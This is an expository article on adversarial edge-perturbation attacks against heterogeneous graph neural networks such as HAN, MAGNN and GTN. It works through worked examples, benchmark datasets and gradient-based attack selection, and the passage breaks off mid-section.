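# Adversarial attacks on heterogeneous graph neural networks and the exposure of metapath-based models

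## What are heterogeneous graphs, metapaths and the networks that use them?

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a homogeneous graph, such as a network of web pages and hyperlinks, all nodes are of one type and all edges are of one type. A heterogeneous graph has more than one type of node or edge. The usual example is a bibliographic database, which has nodes for papers, authors and subjects, with one type of edge between a paper and its authors and another between a paper and its subject.

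A heterogeneous graph neural network (HGNN) is a neural network that takes these types into account. Most research on attacks concerns node classification, in which the network receives the graph, a feature vector for each node and the correct labels of some nodes, and predicts the labels of the rest. Companies use HGNNs in online commerce and security, where someone may profit from a wrong prediction. A few false edges can be enough to cause one.

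### A small graph of papers, authors and subjects

The following example adapts one from *Robust Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Paper p1 has two authors, a1 and a2. Author a1 also wrote p2, and a2 also wrote p3. A third author, a3, wrote 63 other papers, p4 to p66, and has no connection to p1. Papers p1 and p2 belong to subject s1, p3 belongs to s2, and all of a3's papers belong to s3. A node with many edges, such as a3 or s3, is a hub.

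Each type of edge is a relation, so this graph has two: paper–author and paper–subject. A relation has its own adjacency matrix, a table of zeros and ones with a 1 wherever an edge exists. For the first four papers (rows) and the three authors (columns), the paper–author matrix is

$$A_{PA}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A metapath is a fixed sequence of relations. Paper–author–paper, or PAP, leads from a paper to one of its authors and on to a paper by that author. PSP does the same through subjects. The nodes at the far end are the metapath neighbours of the starting node. Multiplying the matrices along the metapath finds them all at once:

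$$A_{PA}A_{PA}^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry counts the PAP routes between two papers. There is one route from p1 to p2, through a1, and one from p1 to p3, through a2. Two routes lead from p1 back to itself, and none leads from p1 to p4. Joining every pair of papers that has a nonzero entry gives the projection, a graph that contains only papers. In it, p1 and p2 are linked directly because they share an author. This step greatly increases the number of edges that come from a hub. The 63 edges between a3 and its papers become 1,953 edges between papers, because every paper by a3 is now linked to every other.

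The projection also loses some information because it records only whether a link exists. Suppose a walker starts at p1, picks one of its authors at random, and then picks one of that author's papers at random. The walker returns to p1 with probability 1/2 and reaches p2 and p3 with probability 1/4 each. Dividing each row of each relation's matrix by its sum and then multiplying the matrices as before gives these transition probabilities, which depend on how many papers each author has written.

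### Ordinary message passing

Most graph neural networks work by message passing: each layer updates a node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours. The standard model for homogeneous graphs is the graph convolutional network (GCN), from Kipf and Welling's *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

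Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node, $\tilde A$ is the adjacency matrix with an added edge from each node to itself, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees in $\tilde A$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. In effect, the layer takes a weighted average of each node's row and its neighbours' rows, and the averaging weights depend only on how many edges each node has.

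A GCN can run on a heterogeneous graph by ignoring the types. Its first layer then updates paper p1 by averaging over p1, a1, a2 and s1. Information about p2 reaches p1 only in the second layer, through a1 or s1, mixed with information from their other neighbours. A GCN can also run on a projection, where p2 is an immediate neighbour of p1. The literature uses the name "GCN" for both, so a comparison with an HGNN means little without knowing which graph the GCN received.

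The graph attention network (GAT) replaces the fixed averaging weights with learned ones. It scores each neighbour from the features of the two nodes, then uses a softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

### HAN and its relatives

*Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (Wang, Ji et al., 2019) introduced HAN, the standard example of a metapath-based model. Such a model aggregates metapath neighbours directly and skips the nodes in between. The user chooses the metapaths, such as PAP and PSP, and HAN applies attention to the projection of each.

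HAN first maps the features of all nodes into a common space. Feature vectors may differ in length and meaning between node types, so HAN multiplies each node's vector by a matrix specific to its type, $h'_i=T_{\phi(i)}h_i$, where $\phi(i)$ is the type of node $i$.

Next comes attention over the metapath neighbours. For a metapath $\Phi$ and a node $i$ with neighbour set $N_i^{\Phi}$, which includes $i$ itself, the weight of neighbour $j$ is

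$$\alpha_{ij}^{\Phi}=\frac{\exp\left(\sigma(a_\Phi^{\top}[h'_i\,\|\,h'_j])\right)}{\sum_{k\in N_i^{\Phi}}\exp\left(\sigma(a_\Phi^{\top}[h'_i\,\|\,h'_k])\right)}$$

The double bar denotes concatenation, and $a_\Phi$ is a learned vector that all node pairs under the metapath share. HAN then uses these weights to sum the neighbours' vectors into $z_i^{\Phi}$, which describes node $i$ based on one metapath. In practice, it runs eight such attention computations in parallel and concatenates the results.

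Because an exponential is never zero, the formula gives every neighbour some weight, however irrelevant that neighbour is. This is called soft attention. The weight depends only on features, not on the number of shared authors or the number of papers each author has written.

Wang and colleagues examined the attention weights for one data-mining paper from the ACM digital library and its neighbours. Under the PAP metapath, the paper itself received the largest weight, followed by two other data-mining papers, and then by neighbours from database research and wireless communication. In this case at least, the attention ranked neighbours sensibly on clean data.

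The last stage is attention over the metapaths. HAN passes every node's $z_i^{\Phi}$ through a small neural layer, compares the result with a learned vector, and averages the scores over all nodes:

$$w_\Phi=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}q^{\top}\tanh(Wz_i^{\Phi}+b)$$

A softmax over these scores gives each metapath a weight $\beta_\Phi$, and a node's final vector is the sum of its $z_i^{\Phi}$ weighted by $\beta_\Phi$. A classifier predicts the node's label from this vector. Because the scores are averaged over nodes, the metapath weights are the same for the whole graph, so HAN cannot lower the weight of PAP for one paper whose author list is misleading.

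*MAGNN* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) changes the middle stage. HAN uses only the two ends of a metapath, so under PAP it ignores author features. MAGNN works on metapath instances, which are concrete routes such as p1–a1–p2, and encodes all the nodes on a route into one vector. The simplest of its three encoders takes their mean. Attention then runs over the routes, so a neighbour reached by two routes counts twice. The model therefore uses the nodes in between, but it still brings p2's features to p1 in a single step.

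The graph transformer network (GTN), introduced by Yun, Jeong and colleagues (2019) in *Graph Transformer Networks*, learns metapaths instead of using hand-picked ones. It starts from the matrices of all relations and forms two mixtures of them with learned weights. Multiplying the mixtures gives a new graph. If the first mixture is nearly all paper–author and the second nearly all author–paper, the product is close to the PAP projection. Further layers lengthen the metapath, but including an identity matrix among the candidates lets the model keep shorter ones. A GCN then runs on the resulting graphs. Lv, Ding and colleagues (2021) report in *Are we really making much progress?* that training GTN on a graph of about 18,000 nodes took 120 GB of memory and 12 hours, compared with 1 GB and ten seconds for a GCN.

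Suppose all papers in the small graph have identical features, so that only structure counts. Under the simplified weights that Zhang and colleagues derive, HAN gives p1, p2 and p3 a weight of 1/3 each when it updates p1. MAGNN and GTN weight each paper by the number of routes to it, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These weights equal the transition probabilities only because a1 and a2 have written the same number of papers.

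### Models that follow one edge at a time

One-hop typed models pass messages only along actual edges and treat each relation differently. They need no metapaths. The oldest of the three that recur in this literature is the relational graph convolutional network (RGCN), from *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2017), by Schlichtkrull, Kipf and colleagues. It gives every relation $r$ its own weight matrix:

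$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\sum_{r}\sum_{j\in N_i^{r}}\frac{1}{c_{i,r}}W_r^{(l)}h_j^{(l)}+W_0^{(l)}h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

When $c_{i,r}$ is the number of neighbours under relation $r$, the model averages p1's author vectors and p1's subject vectors separately. It then applies a separate transformation to each average and adds the results to a transformed copy of p1's own vector.

The heterogeneous graph transformer (HGT; Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2020) replaces these averages with attention. Its weight matrices for an edge depend on the edge's meta relation, which consists of the types of the source node, the edge and the target node. SimpleHGN, which Lv and colleagues built as a strong and simple baseline, is a GAT whose attention score includes a learned vector for each edge type. It also carries each node's vector forward from one layer to the next and scales the output vectors to length one.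 In all three models, p2 can influence p1 only through a node connected to both, such as a1, and only after two layers.

The boundary between the two families is not always clear. *HiSE* (2026) divides HGNNs into metapath-based and relation-based methods and classifies HetSANN as relation-based. *GHAttack* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2026) sorts models by whether they use metapaths explicitly, implicitly or not at all, and lists HetSANN and GTN as implicit. HAN, RGCN, HGT and SimpleHGN each fall clearly into one family.

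Metapaths add little accuracy. Lv and colleagues reran twelve HGNNs with their original code and found that a plain GAT, given the full graph without types, generally matched or beat them. On their version of the ACM data, HAN reached a Micro-F1 (the share of correct predictions) of 90.8%, GAT 92.2% and SimpleHGN 93.4%. A later reproduction, *Are Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks Truly Effective for Node Classification?* (2025), found that elaborate HGNNs do not consistently outperform RGCN either. On Freebase, a large knowledge graph, RGCN scored 66.8% in this reproduction but 58.3% in Lv and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. If tuning or set-up can change one model's score by eight points, a gap of a point or two between papers is weak evidence that one model is better.

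### What the attacker knows and may do

An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's parameters are fixed, while a poisoning attack changes the training data. Most work on attacking HGNNs concerns evasion against a chosen target node, and the attacker usually wants the model to give that node any wrong label.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting of Li and colleagues, the attacker has the graph, the training labels, and the victim model's architecture and parameters. In their grey-box setting, the attacker has the graph and the training labels but knows nothing about the victim. The attacker then trains a surrogate model, finds changes that damage it, and hopes they also work on the victim. Some authors call this setting a "non-strict" black box. In a strict black-box setting, the attacker lacks even the training data and typically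 has only the victim's answers to queries. An attack is adaptive if its designer knows which defence it will face and accounts for it.

Attackers most commonly add or delete edges. Node and edge types limit which edges they can add, since a paper–author edge can only join a paper to an author. Many attacks change only edges connected to the target node, because earlier work on homogeneous graphs found these direct changes more effective than changes further away. An attacker may instead inject new nodes, such as an invented author, and connect them to existing ones.

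The budget $\Delta$ limits the number of changes, usually per target node:

$$\sum_{r}\lVert A_r-\tilde A_r\rVert_1\le\Delta$$

where $\tilde A_r$ is now the matrix of relation $r$ after the attack. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *HGAttack*, test budgets of one, three and five, and Li and colleagues use five unless they state otherwise. Five edges are a tiny share of a graph with thousands. For the target they are a lot. A paper in the ACM data has on average about three authors and one subject, so a budget of five exceeds the number of edges it had to begin with. Results at a budget of one therefore tell more about how fragile a model is.

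### Measuring the damage

Micro-F1 pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before computing the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When each node has exactly one label, every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so Micro-F1 equals the share of nodes that the model classifies correctly. A lower Micro-F1 after an attack means the attack was more effective.

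For evasion attacks, the attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack turns wrong. For backdoor attacks, which train a model to respond to a hidden trigger, it is the share of triggered nodes that receive the attacker's label. If a model classifies 450 of 500 target nodes correctly before an evasion attack and 90 afterwards, Micro-F1 falls from 90% to 18%. The attack success rate is 360 out of 450, or 80%, assuming no wrong prediction became right. Two datasets can end at the same Micro-F1 but have different success rates because they started at different levels. Under the same assumption, a fall from 90% to 20% means a success rate of 78%, whereas a fall from 60% to 20% means 67%.

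### The ACM, DBLP and IMDB benchmarks

Three datasets appear in nearly every study. ACM and DBLP describe computer science publications, and IMDB describes films. Wang and colleagues used them in this form:

| Dataset | Nodes to classify | Nodes by type | Metapaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Papers, 3 research areas | 3,025 papers, 5,835 authors, 56 subjects | PAP, PSP |
| DBLP | Authors, 4 research areas | 4,057 authors, 14,328 papers, 20 conferences, 8,789 terms | APA, APCPA, APTPA |
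| IMDB | Movies, 3 genres | 4,780 movies, 5,841 actors, 2,269 directors | MAM, MDM |

Each letter in a metapath stands for a node type, so APCPA joins two authors who have published at the same conference. There are 14,328 papers and only 20 conferences, so each conference is a hub with about 700 papers on average. Scores on IMDB are much lower than on the other two datasets, often around 60%. Fu and colleagues suspect the labels are the cause, because a film in the original data has several genres and they kept only the first.

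Other papers use the same names for different graphs. The total number of nodes varies with the model or benchmark that a version comes from (HGB is the Heterogeneous Graph Benchmark of Lv and colleagues):

| Dataset | HAN version | GTN version | MAGNN version | HGB version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 8,916 | 8,994 | not used | 10,942 |
| DBLP | 27,194 | 18,405 | 26,128 | 26,128 |
| IMDB | 12,890 | 12,772 | 11,616 | 21,420 |

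Some of these differences are harmless. Yun and colleagues report 25,922 edges for ACM, exactly twice the 12,961 that Li and colleagues report, because Yun and colleagues count each edge once in each direction. Other differences change the task. The GTN version of DBLP has no terms, which rules out the metapath APTPA. The HGB version of ACM keeps the citations between papers, which HAN and GTN discard, so a one-hop typed model has other papers as immediate neighbours and an attacker has another relation to tamper with. The HGB version of IMDB has five genres and allows several per film, so Micro-F1 is no longer the share of correctly classified nodes. Attack results on "ACM" or "IMDB" can therefore be compared within a paper, but comparing them across papers requires checking that the graphs are the same.

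## How can one false edge dominate what a metapath-based model sees?

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2022 paper was the first systematic study of attacks on HGNNs, give two causes for the fragility of metapath-based models. The first is perturbation enlargement. A false edge to a hub makes every node behind the hub a direct neighbour of the target, so the edge's influence grows with the size of the hub. The second is soft attention, which always gives each of these neighbours some weight. We can calculate both effects using just the small graph of papers and authors.

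### One false author and 63 false neighbours

Suppose an attacker adds a single edge between p1 and a3, the author of 63 other papers. Under the metapath PAP, p1 had three neighbours before the attack: itself, p2 and p3. It now has 66, because it shares a3 with p4 to p66.

Zhang and colleagues compare the weights that each model would give these neighbours if all papers had identical features. HAN gives each neighbour 1/66, so the 63 false ones together receive 63/66 of the weight. MAGNN and GTN weight each neighbour by the number of routes that lead to it from p1. Three routes lead from p1 back to itself, one through each author, and one leads to each of the other 65 papers. The false neighbours account for 63 of these 68 routes, so they receive 63/68 of the weight.

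A random walker starting from p1, by contrast, picks a3 with probability 1/3. Author a3 now has 64 papers, counting p1, so the walker ends at each of the 63 false neighbours with probability 1/192, or 63/192 in total. This total stays below 1/3 however many papers a3 has written, because two thirds of all walks go through a1 or a2.

| | p1 itself | p2 and p3 together | p4 to p66 together |
|---|---|---|---|
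| Random walk | 65/192 (33.9%) | 64/192 (33.3%) | 63/192 (32.8%) |
| HAN | 1/66 (1.5%) | 2/66 (3.0%) | 63/66 (95.5%) |
| MAGNN and GTN | 3/68 (4.4%) | 2/68 (2.9%) | 63/68 (92.6%) |

Zhang and colleagues use the walk as the baseline, by which the false author should have at most a third of the influence because one author in three is false. HAN gives the false author nearly three times that share.

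If one number represents each paper's features, say +1 for papers in p1's own field and −1 for papers by a3, a classifier can predict p1's field from the sign of the weighted average. The walk's weights give an average of +0.34, so the classifier labels p1 correctly, but HAN's weights give −0.91, which puts p1 in the wrong field.

The figure of 63/68 simplifies what MAGNN and GTN compute. MAGNN encodes whole routes, and Fu and colleagues include the target in each encoding. With their mean encoder, p1 supplies a third of every route's vector, a3 supplies a third of the 64 routes that pass through it, and each false paper supplies a third of its own route. Together, a3 and the false papers supply 127/204 of the total, or 62%. For GTN, the equations of Yun and colleagues normalise the route counts and then add a link from each node to itself. Taken literally, this gives the target an additional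 half of the weight and cuts the false papers' share to 46%. The simplified figures therefore probably overstate the exposure of MAGNN and GTN, whereas HAN's equations don't dilute the false papers' share in either of these ways.

### How the share depends on the hub and the honest neighbours

The same reasoning works for any target. Let the paper have $d$ authors after the attack, one of them false. The false author has $k$ papers, counting the target, and none of the others was already a neighbour of the target. The target has $m$ honest metapath neighbours, itself included. The false edge brings in $k-1$ new neighbours, so under equal weights their share is

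$$s_{\text{HAN}}=\frac{k-1}{m+k-1}$$

The walker must first pick the false author, with probability $1/d$, and then pick one of that author's papers other than the target:

$$s_{\text{walk}}=\frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}=\frac{k-1}{dk}<\frac{1}{d}$$

For a model that counts routes, let $r$ be the number of routes through the real authors. The false author adds $k$ more, one of which returns to the target, so the share is $(k-1)/(r+k)$. In the example $d=3$, $m=3$ and $r=4$, which gives the following shares for false authors of different sizes:

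| Papers by the false author, counting the target ($k$) | HAN | Route counting | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 (25.0%) | 1/6 (16.7%) | 1/6 (16.7%) |
| 10 | 9/12 (75.0%) | 9/14 (64.3%) | 9/30 (30.0%) |
| 64 | 63/66 (95.5%) | 63/68 (92.6%) | 63/192 (32.8%) |

As $k$ grows, HAN's share approaches 1 and the walk's approaches $1/d$, so the enlargement factor approaches $d$. A paper in the ACM data has 3.33 authors on average, according to *Hierarchical Contrastive Learning Enhanced Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (2023). For a typical target, the walk therefore gives a false author at most about a quarter of the weight, while HAN can give it about four times as much.

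An author of 63 papers is an extreme case. In the version of ACM that Zhao and colleagues use, the 90th percentile of degree among the nodes attached to papers is only three. But when the target has three honest neighbours, even a false author with three other papers ($k=4$) receives half of HAN's weight, compared with a quarter under the walk.

The enlargement also depends on $m$. HAN's share exceeds the walk's only if $m-1<(d-1)k$, which roughly means that the false author has written more than the real authors have on average. In ACM, 3,025 papers divide among 56 subjects, about 54 papers each. If the attacker gives a paper a second subject of average size, then $m=54$, $k=55$ and $d=2$. HAN gives the false neighbours 50% and the walk gives them 49%. There is almost no enlargement because the real subject has about as many papers as the false one. The attack is still serious, because the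 paper had only one real subject.

With enough false edges, false papers dominate the walk too. If an attacker adds five authors like a3 to a paper with two real authors, and their papers do not overlap, a walker picks a false author five times out of seven. The false papers then hold 70% of the walk's weight, compared with 99% of HAN's. Weights based on transition probabilities remove the advantage of attacking through a hub, but they do not correct for an author list that is mostly false. This matters for the defence that Zhang and colleagues built on these weights.

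Researchers who used metapaths to link genes to diseases encountered the hub problem before HGNNs existed. In *Heterogeneous Network Edge Prediction*, the simplest measure of relatedness is the number of routes along a metapath. Routes through high-degree nodes make up much of that count, although these nodes often represent broad, uninformative concepts. Dividing the total by one overall figure did not solve the problem, because routes through hubs need a different correction from routes through low-degree nodes. The transition probability corrects each route separately at every step.

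### Why attention does not correct the weights

The weights above are based on identical features, but real papers on data mining and on wireless communication use different words. Attention could in principle use this difference to give the false neighbours less weight. How large a difference in scores would this take?

Suppose $n$ false neighbours all have the same attention score, and $m$ honest neighbours all score higher by $g$. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the ratio of false to honest weight is

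$$\frac{\text{false}}{\text{honest}}=\frac{n}{m}\,e^{-g}$$

The false papers stay below half the weight only if the gap $g$ exceeds $\ln(n/m)$. With 63 false papers and 3 genuine ones, this threshold is $\ln 21$, or about 3.0, so each genuine paper must receive more than 21 times the weight of each false one. A gap of 1 leaves the false papers with 89% of the weight, a gap of 2 with 74%, and a gap of 5 with 12%.

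An attention mechanism can therefore rank every neighbour correctly and still fail. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, the three honest papers together receive 0.29 of the weight and the false ones receive 0.71 in total, even though the average honest paper gets more than eight times as much as the average false one, a gap of about 2.1.

This is a general problem with softmax. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, then no item among $n$ can receive more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the weight at the usual temperature of one. Every item's weight therefore shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) shows that when scores are bounded, a group that keeps growing eventually takes almost all the weight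 from a group of fixed size. Both studies concern long transformer inputs, but a hub's papers have the same effect on a target's neighbourhood.

The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of false neighbours, so 1,000 of them against 3 honest ones would call for a gap of 5.8. Zhang and colleagues stress that soft attention cannot assign a weight of exactly zero, but a gap of 6 would do nearly as well in the example, leaving the 63 false papers with 5% of the weight. This helps only if a trained model produces gaps that large. For comparison, Veličković and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores in two Gemma language models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 in one and 5.8 in the other. HAN is a very different model, but a gap of 3 between whole groups of neighbours would be large by this standard.

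There are reasons to doubt that HAN learns such gaps. It trains on clean graphs, where most metapath neighbours are helpful. Zhao and colleagues found that, for each ACM paper, an average of only 7% of its authors' papers have a different label. With so few bad neighbours, training puts little pressure on HAN to suppress them strongly. *Simple and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) replaced HAN's attention over neighbours with equal weights. Averaged over 20 runs, Micro-F1 went from 93.1% to 93.2% on DBLP and from 90.2% to 90.5% on ACM. Wang and colleagues had reported a small gain from the same attention, so the evidence on clean accuracy is mixed, but neither result suggests that HAN depends on sharp distinctions between neighbours.

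The form of the attention adds another obstacle. HAN scores a pair of nodes in the same way as GAT, and its formula splits into one term for the target and one for the neighbour:

$$e_{ij}=\sigma\left(b^{\top}h'_i+c^{\top}h'_j\right)$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are the two halves of the learned vector $a_\Phi$. For a given target $i$, the first term is the same for every neighbour. If $\sigma$ is increasing, like the leaky ReLU that GAT uses, the order of the neighbours depends only on $c^{\top}h'_j$. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that a GAT layer therefore ranks nodes in the same order for every target, which they call static attention. The target's features affect only how sharply the weights fall off along that order.

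This is a handicap on an attacked graph. Suppose the attention learns to score wireless papers 3 points above data-mining papers. When the target is a wireless paper and the false neighbours concern data mining, the false share falls from 95.5% to about half, but when the roles are reversed it rises to 99.8%. Wang and colleagues found a sensible ranking for one data-mining paper, but this does not rule out such a fixed preference, since favouring data-mining papers across the whole graph would produce the same ranking. HAN's eight parallel attention computations reduce the limitation, because each can rank neighbours in its own order.

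Brody and colleagues proposed GATv2, a small change to GAT that lets the order depend on the target. It held up better than GAT when they added random false edges to homogeneous graphs. But GATv2 still uses softmax, so the gap of $\ln(n/m)$ is still necessary.

Zhang and colleagues describe one case from a trained HAN, in which the target was an ACM paper on wireless communication with six neighbours under PAP. The attacker added one edge, linking the paper to an author with 63 papers, mostly about data mining. HAN then gave positive weight to all 63, which distorted the target's vector. With equal weights, these papers would have received about nine tenths of the total, and the six original neighbours would have needed scores roughly 2.4 higher to keep half. The case confirms that the mechanism operates in a real model, but measured losses in accuracy are needed to show how often it causes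 errors, because a single chosen example cannot.

Replacing the weighted average with a more robust statistic would not be enough either. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) replaces the average with a statistic resembling a median. Its breakdown point, the share of corrupted inputs at which an attacker can push the output arbitrarily far, is 0.5, the best possible value, but 95% of p1's neighbours in the projection are false. Any method that treats all these neighbours as equally credible will produce an output that reflects the false majority, so a successful defence has to remove neighbours or weight them by how the target reaches them.

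### What happens on longer metapaths

The only intermediate node in PAP is an author, so the attacker needs a prolific one to add many false neighbours. Longer metapaths can already include a hub, such as the conference in the middle of APCPA on DBLP. If the attacker credits the target author with one false paper, everyone who has published at that paper's conference becomes a neighbour, whichever of the conference's papers the attacker picks.

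This makes a large difference to the size of the projections. For DBLP's 4,057 authors, *Multi-view Contrastive Graph Clustering* (2021) lists 11,113 co-author links (APA), 5,000,495 links through a shared conference (APCPA) and 6,776,335 through a shared term (APTPA). If these figures count each pair in both directions and include one self-link per author, as their size and parity suggest, the average author has about 3 neighbours under APA, 1,233 under APCPA and 1,670 under APTPA, counting themselves.

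A longer metapath does not automatically give the attacker a larger share, because the real neighbourhood grows too. Suppose an author has five papers, all at one conference with 500 authors, and the attacker adds a sixth from another conference with 500 different authors. HAN gives half of the weight to the 500 real neighbours and half to the 500 false ones, whereas a random walk would follow the false paper one time in six. The false conference has three times as much influence in HAN as in the walk because the projection does not record that five papers lead to one conference and only one to the other. Counting routes preserves this difference and, if the two conferences have equally many papers and authors per paper, gives the false side about one sixth of the weight, the same as the walk.

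An average DBLP author already has 1,233 of the 4,057 authors as APCPA neighbours, so under equal weights false edges can raise the false share to at most 70%. Under APA, a typical false paper adds few new neighbours because a DBLP paper has only 1.4 listed authors on average, and this usually limits the false share. Most of the potential for damage on DBLP therefore lies in the longer metapaths, where the harmful hub is the conference or term one step beyond the end of the false edge. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that most of the papers their attack chose on DBLP were not hubs themselves.

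Dropping the long metapaths would hurt performance on clean data. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network with Multi-view Representation Learning* (2021) tested the three DBLP metapaths one at a time on clean data, and APCPA and APTPA did better than APA. Yang and colleagues compared variants of HAN that could all reach nodes four steps away. A single layer with metapaths of up to four steps reached a Micro-F1 of 94.0% on DBLP, while four layers of one step each reached 90.4%. They suggest that stacked layers blur the meanings of different routes, whereas a long metapath keeps them separate. However, the direct connection to distant nodes that helps on clean data also allows a false edge to connect a node to false distant neighbors.

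The choice of metapaths also determines how many views of the target a false edge corrupts. In ACM, a false paper–author edge affects PAP but not PSP. In DBLP, all three metapaths begin with an author–paper edge, so one false edge corrupts every view. Zhang and colleagues say this is why the models they tested were more vulnerable on DBLP. They also found that HAN withstood false paper–author edges better when it used both PAP and PSP than when it used PAP alone.

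In the one-number example, PAP gives −0.91 for p1 under attack. If PSP still gives +1 and HAN weights the two metapaths equally, the result is +0.05, which barely keeps the correct sign. PSP no longer provides this protection once the attacker can alter subjects too.

### The same false neighbours in an ordinary GCN

These calculations need only one type of node in the final graph. Any model that runs on the projection, including a GCN, treats p4 to p66 as immediate neighbours of p1. If each row of the adjacency matrix is divided by its sum, the GCN gives every neighbour a weight of 1/66, the same weight HAN gives when the features are identical.

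The standard GCN divides by the square roots of both nodes' degrees instead. After the attack, p1 has 66 links in the projection, p2 and p3 have 2 each, and every false paper has 64, counting each paper's link to itself. The unnormalised weights are therefore $1/\sqrt{66\cdot 2}=0.087$ for p2 and for p3, $1/66=0.015$ for p1, and $1/\sqrt{66\cdot 64}=0.015$ for each false paper. The degree correction reduces the false papers' share, but they still hold 84% of the total weight because there are so many of them.

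The same GCN is much less exposed when it runs on the original graph with the types ignored. There p1 has five immediate neighbours, counting itself: a1, a2, a3, s1 and p1. With row normalisation, a3 receives 1/5 of the weight in the layer that updates p1. The vector for a3 is itself an average over 65 nodes, 63 of which are false papers, so the false papers' weight through two layers is $1/5\times 63/65$, or 19%. The diagram that Zhang and colleagues use to explain the contrast with HAN shows this kind of GCN, since its messages from p4 to p66 have to pass through a3. According to Zhao and colleagues, however, Zhang and colleagues designed their attack using a GCN on a single projection, which is much more exposed.

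Taking node types into account does not cause the enlargement either. RGCN, a one-hop typed model, averages p1's three authors, and each author's vector averages that author's papers. Before the learned transformations, the false papers' weight within the author relation is $1/3\times 63/64$, or 63/192, which is the transition probability. Enlargement is therefore a doubtful explanation for why HGNNs in general are vulnerable. *HeTa* (2025) nevertheless cites Zhang and colleagues for the claim that HGNNs are often vulnerable because the coupling of different nodes and relations amplifies perturbations. The derivation supports that claim for models that flatten a metapath into direct links. If one-hop typed models also fail under attack, enlargement cannot be most of the explanation.

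Even metapaths can do without the enlargement. SeHGNN, the model that Yang and colleagues built after their experiments with HAN, gathers features along each metapath with the product

$$X^{P}=\hat A_{c,c_1}\hat A_{c_1,c_2}\cdots\hat A_{c_{l-1},c_l}X^{c_l}$$

where each $\hat A$ is the matrix of one relation with its rows divided by their sums. This product contains the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues also describe the step as a mean over all routes, which would give 63/68 in the example, but the matrix formula gives 63/192. They chose it for speed, since it avoids listing the metapath neighbours and needs computing only once before training. SeHGNN matched or beat earlier HGNNs on clean benchmarks, so weights that limit a false hub need not cost accuracy.

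## How do attackers choose which edges to change?

An attacker who wants to change one prediction has to pick a few edges out of thousands. The version of ACM that Zhao and colleagues use has 5,912 authors and 57 subjects, so an attacker can add or delete any of 5,969 edges for a single paper. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose five of them, too many to test one by one.

Formally, the attacker looks for altered relation matrices $\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_R$ within the budget that solve

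$$\max_{\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_R}\ \mathcal L\left(f(\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_R,X)_v,\;y_v\right)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $X$ holds the node features, $y_v$ is the label of the target $v$, and the loss $\mathcal L$ is large when the prediction is wrong. In the grey-box setting, a surrogate replaces $f$. The matrix entries can only be 0 or 1, which rules out the small steps that ordinary optimisation relies on.

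### Ranking edges by gradient

As a shortcut, attackers usually treat each adjacency-matrix entry as a real number and compute the derivative of the loss with respect to it. Adding a missing edge should raise the loss if the derivative is positive, and deleting an existing edge should raise it if the derivative is negative. The attacker makes the change that should raise the loss most, recomputes the derivatives on the altered graph, and repeats until the budget runs out.

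However, a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and adding an edge is a large one. In the small graph, p1 has three honest neighbours under PAP (including itself), worth +1 each. Suppose a false author brings in $n$ other papers worth −1 each. If the false edge has strength $w$ and the model takes a plain weighted average, the result is $(3-nw)/(3+nw)$. Its derivative at $w=0$ is $-2n/3$, but raising $w$ from 0 to 1 changes the result by $-2n/(3+n)$.

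| Other papers by the false author ($n$) | Derivative at $w=0$ | Real change from adding the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | −6.00 | −1.50 |
| 63 | −42.00 | −1.91 |

The derivative is seven times as large for the author with 63 other papers as for the one with nine. The actual change is only 27% larger, and either author would cause p1 to be misclassified. A gradient attack may therefore select hubs even where an author with far fewer papers would be enough.

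The choice of loss also matters. With cross-entropy, the standard training loss, a surrogate that is almost certain of its answer has a loss near zero and a gradient near zero, so the ranking becomes meaningless. Zhao and colleagues ran into this and switched to the label of the runner-up class in such cases. Li and colleagues instead minimise a margin, following Shang, Zhang and colleagues in *Transferable Structure-based Adversarial Attack of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (2023):

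$$\mathcal L_{\text{margin}}=\max\left(z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j,\;-\kappa\right)$$

The $z$ values are the model's class scores before the softmax. The margin gives a useful gradient no matter how confident the model is, and it stops rewarding a larger lead once a wrong class is ahead by $\kappa$, which Li and colleagues set to 5.

### Why attacks on homogeneous graphs transfer poorly

Most HGNN code stores a list of edges and computes messages only along those edges. A missing edge therefore has no gradient, so an attacker who uses such code directly can rank deletions by gradient but not additions.

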